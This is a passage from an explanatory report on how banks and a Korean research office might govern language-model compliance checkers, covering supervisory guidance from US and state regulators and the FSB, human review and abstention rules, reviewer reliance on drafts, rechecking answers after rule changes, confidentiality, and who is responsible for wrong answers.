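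Other statements are harder to interpret. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents retail banks, told the US government that banks were already using AI for internal and customer-facing work. This is too general to show whether any of them use it to interpret regulations. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) has announced an initiative to develop supervisory technology with private companies, but this is still a plan. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, has collected case studies from financial institutions, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. The FSB chose them to illustrate good practice, so they are unlikely to include many failures.

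None of this shows whether an organisation broke fewer rules after it began using a language model. The study of American broker-dealers followed record-keeping software for eight years and had a comparison group. There seems to be no equivalent study of language models, so a firm's own tests and error records are the best evidence it can get.

### What supervisors ask banks

American banks have long followed guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. In April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 version. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance, excludes generative AI, which includes language models, because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance would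 therefore probably cover neither part of a bank's compliance checker built from a language model and hand-written rules.

State supervisors published their own guide that September. They oversee about 79 percent of American banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The guide is for examiners who assess the use and risks of AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms (CSBS, 2026). It lists questions they may ask and documents they may request, and includes a set of risk tiers. It also covers generative AI (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*). By mid-November the states were making these assessments part of routine supervision (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*).

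The OCC's framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), followed on 4 November. The title is misleading because the OCC follows a recent executive order in using "super intelligence" for everything the law previously called artificial intelligence, including ordinary chatbots.

The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. The right level of control depends on how much harm an error could do, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people watch it, rather than on how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, a program that files reports with a regulator needs stricter controls than a more advanced model that only answers a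 compliance officer's questions.

The framework has 16 components, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises most of them. For a compliance checker, an examiner's questions might include these:

- What is the tool for, what is it not for, and when must a person review its answers or suspend it?
- Which executive is accountable for it, and who owns this particular use?
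- Does the bank monitor rare errors that could do serious harm, as well as average performance?
- Does the bank reassess the tool after a material change?

The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026), and nothing in it is enforceable. But banks typically comply closely with such guidance, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). Before the framework appeared, examiners were already questioning lenders in June 2026 about data access, human oversight, "kill switches" and plans for leaving a vendor, according to The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026).

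Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists 12 practices that the Financial Stability Board (FSB) proposed in June, including data governance, explainability and human oversight. The FSB (2026) took comments until 22 July. An official of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led the work, and the FSB planned to issue a final version later in the year, according to Scottish Financial News' *FSB consults on sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include tools that decide whether a person gets a loan but probably not tools that answer staff questions about spending rules.

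### Dividing questions between the system and staff

Human oversight can mean a person "in the loop", who approves each answer before anyone uses it, or a person "on the loop", who lets the system answer directly but monitors it and can step in. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's framework lets banks choose between them according to the consequences, the volume of work and how reversible mistakes are.

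The system can also abstain, which means that it declines to answer or reports that the evidence does not settle the question. The Korean research office could divide its questions like this:

| Question | What the system does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Which form do we use for the spending report? | Answers with a citation | Check a sample each month |
| Does an instrument quoted at 28 million won need approval? | Asks about tax, installation and the original plan, then answers | Check a sample, mostly near the threshold |
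| May we give our German partner another €15,000? | Drafts an answer and lists the provisions | Approve or correct the draft before the team sees it |
| Has the German partner made enough effort to follow the spending rules? | Shows Article 28(6) of the Cost-Use Standards and abstains | Decide |

Submitting the wrong form does little harm because the office can submit the right one later. An unapproved instrument could do as much harm as an unapproved payment to Germany, but staff can test a numerical rule in advance, and the system can prompt them for the few facts it needs. The question about payments to Germany depends on several provisions and comes up too rarely for staff to test it this way.

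Within each type of question, the system also needs a signal for when to refer a case. One option is the model's own confidence. In an example from the FSB's draft, people intervene when the AI's outputs have low confidence. Shankar S objected in a response to the consultation that oversight should be independent of the system it oversees. Relying on the model's confidence is a serious problem in compliance, because a model that never received Article 74 can report high confidence in an answer that omits it. Running the model several times won't help if every run uses the same outdated rules.

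The office can add referral signals that do not depend on the model's judgment. It could refer every case in which the amount is within 10 percent of a threshold, a cited provision has changed in the past six months, or the user has not confirmed a decisive fact such as the type of institution. It could also refer every answer that a large sum needs no approval, since missing a required approval does far more harm than applying for one needlessly.

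### How abstention changes review time and missed breaches

Imagine an office that receives 1,000 questions a year about planned spending. In 100 of them, the plan would breach a rule. The following assumptions are invented, but an office could replace them with figures from its own tests:

- If the system answers everything, it overlooks 20 of the 100 breaches.
- When it abstains, it refers the question to a reviewer, who spends 30 minutes on it and overlooks 5 percent of the breaches among the referred questions.
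- Its signals work fairly well. The first 100 questions it refers contain 8 of the 20 breaches that it would have overlooked, the first 300 contain 14 and the first 600 contain 18.
- An hour of review costs 50,000 won, and needless applications cost nothing.

| Questions referred | Review hours | Breaches among them | Missed by the system | Missed by the reviewer | Missed in total | Review cost per additional breach avoided |
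|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 0.36 million won |
| 300 | 150 | 40 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 million won |
| 600 | 300 | 80 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.75 million won |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 million won |

The last column compares each row with the one above. Going from 100 to 300 referrals, for example, takes another 100 hours, which cost 5 million won, and avoids five more breaches.

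The best abstention rate depends on what a missed breach costs. If each one leads to a repayment of 22.5 million won, as with the extra money for the German laboratory, a person should review all 1,000 questions. The system then saves time only if it speeds up each review. If the questions are about travel claims and a missed breach costs 500,000 won, only the first 100 referrals are worth their cost. A single abstention rate for the whole office would be too low for some questions and too high for others.

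The quality of the signals matters as much as the rate. If the system referred 300 questions at random, the office would spend the same 150 hours but miss about 15 or 16 breaches instead of 8.

### Reviewers who trust the draft

The table assumes that reviewers work out each answer for themselves. In practice, they will often see the system's draft first, and a wrong draft may be well written and cite a real article.

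If reviewers approved half of the drafts that overlooked a breach, and still missed 5 percent of the other breaches, a review of all 1,000 questions would miss 14 breaches (10 + 4). That is one more than the office would miss if it referred only 100 questions to a reviewer who worked independently. Checking drafts would be faster than starting from nothing, but the office would be paying for ten times as many reviews.

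Reviewers may also get worse with time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people need practice to stay competent at overseeing an AI system, and that the AI now does the work that gave them this practice. This is plausible for compliance, where staff learn how the tiers fit together mostly by looking things up. How quickly they would lose that knowledge is an open question.

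An office can measure the problem by adding drafts with known errors to the queue and counting how many of the errors reviewers catch. For perhaps one question in ten, it can also have the reviewer list the governing provisions before opening the draft. A reviewer who has already written down Articles 28, 73 and 74 will notice if the draft omits one of them. The exercise also keeps reviewers in practice at identifying the relevant provisions themselves.

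### Rechecking answers after an amendment

A correct answer can become wrong when a rule changes, so the office should store the cited provisions and their fingerprints with every answer. When a fingerprint changes, a program can list the earlier answers, code and pending applications that rely on that provision.

Many of those answers need no correction. If the ministry lowered the equipment threshold from 30 million to 20 million won, the old rule would normally still apply to a 25-million-won instrument that a university had already bought. An instrument the university had cleared but not yet ordered might need approval, depending on the transitional rules. A reviewer should start with plans that nobody has carried out yet.

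This method misses new provisions, because no earlier answer cites them. The office can use the text of the new provision to search for old questions it might affect. It should also repeat its test questions whenever the supplier replaces the model, since the answers can change even if the rules do not.

### Confidential facts and in-house models

For *Towards Human-Centered RegTech*, Hu, Yao and Lu (2025) interviewed 24 professionals in fields such as law, healthcare and technology about their use of language models. They recruited participants between July and September 2024, focusing on fields with strict compliance duties. The interviews covered language models in general, not compliance checkers.

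The professionals worried most that a model might leak what they typed. A management consultant compared using one to throwing trade secrets "into a black box". Many removed names or gave the model fewer details. They also worried about copyright and false output, and said they treated every answer as an unverified draft. One analyst complained that this was "just adding to my 'auditing' workload". These habits are self-reported, and reviewers who say they check everything may still accept a fluent draft when they are busy.

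Removing details is risky in compliance because the facts that identify a client can also decide which rule applies. If an employee replaces a company's name with "an institution", the prompt no longer shows which cap on staff bonuses applies. If they round a pre-tax price of 28 million won to "about 25 million", the purchase seems to fall below the approval threshold even after tax.

A firm can avoid sending these facts to an outside provider by running a model on its own computers. This usually means using a smaller model, but the loss of quality may be modest. On the Korean research questions, the open model Qwen3.6-35B did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B was clearly worse at citing the right articles. A firm can also divide the work between a large outside model and a small internal one, as Code-as-Auditor does. An internal system can still leak information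 by showing one department's files to another, so its search should return only files that the person using it is allowed to see.

From their interviews, Hu and colleagues conclude that professionals need warnings suited to their task, automatic removal of personal details, checklists, and the final say over the model's suggestions. These are the researchers' proposals, not a ranking of what users requested. The interviewees also found it hard to trace an answer's source. Systems that list each claim under a provision now partly solve this problem.

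### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

An organisation stays responsible for following the law whatever software it uses. Under the OCC's framework, according to Morrison Foerster, AI does not change banks' underlying legal obligations. Likewise, if the Korean university pays its German partner without approval, the funding agency recovers the money from the university, not from its software supplier.

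The university's contract with the supplier determines whether it can then recover anything from them. Insurance may not cover the loss. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, cites a report that standard policies leave significant gaps in coverage and that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. That growth is little evidence of how often anyone sues over wrong compliance advice.

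Responsibility is often unclear inside an organisation. A corporate counsel told Hu and colleagues that the company had no formal AI policy, so staff worked in a "gray area". Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks have to face the risks even without definitive guidance from regulators.

Dividing responsibility by task is less simple than making the reviewer answer for everything, but it is fairer, because the reviewer does not choose the software or the number of drafts to check in a day. One person keeps the stored rules current, the person asking the question vouches for the facts, and the reviewer answers for the drafts they approve. A senior manager answers for the decision to let some questions skip review.

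This works only if the system logs the question, the facts supplied, the versions of the provisions, the draft and any changes the reviewer made. In the German case, the log might show that the system relied on item 7 of Article 73(1) instead of item 8 and that the reviewer approved the draft after 20 seconds. The office would then need to correct the cross-reference and give reviewers more time. If the log showed instead that the team had blamed the exchange rate for the whole increase and never mentioned the extra tests, the office would need to change the questions it asks before giving an answer.
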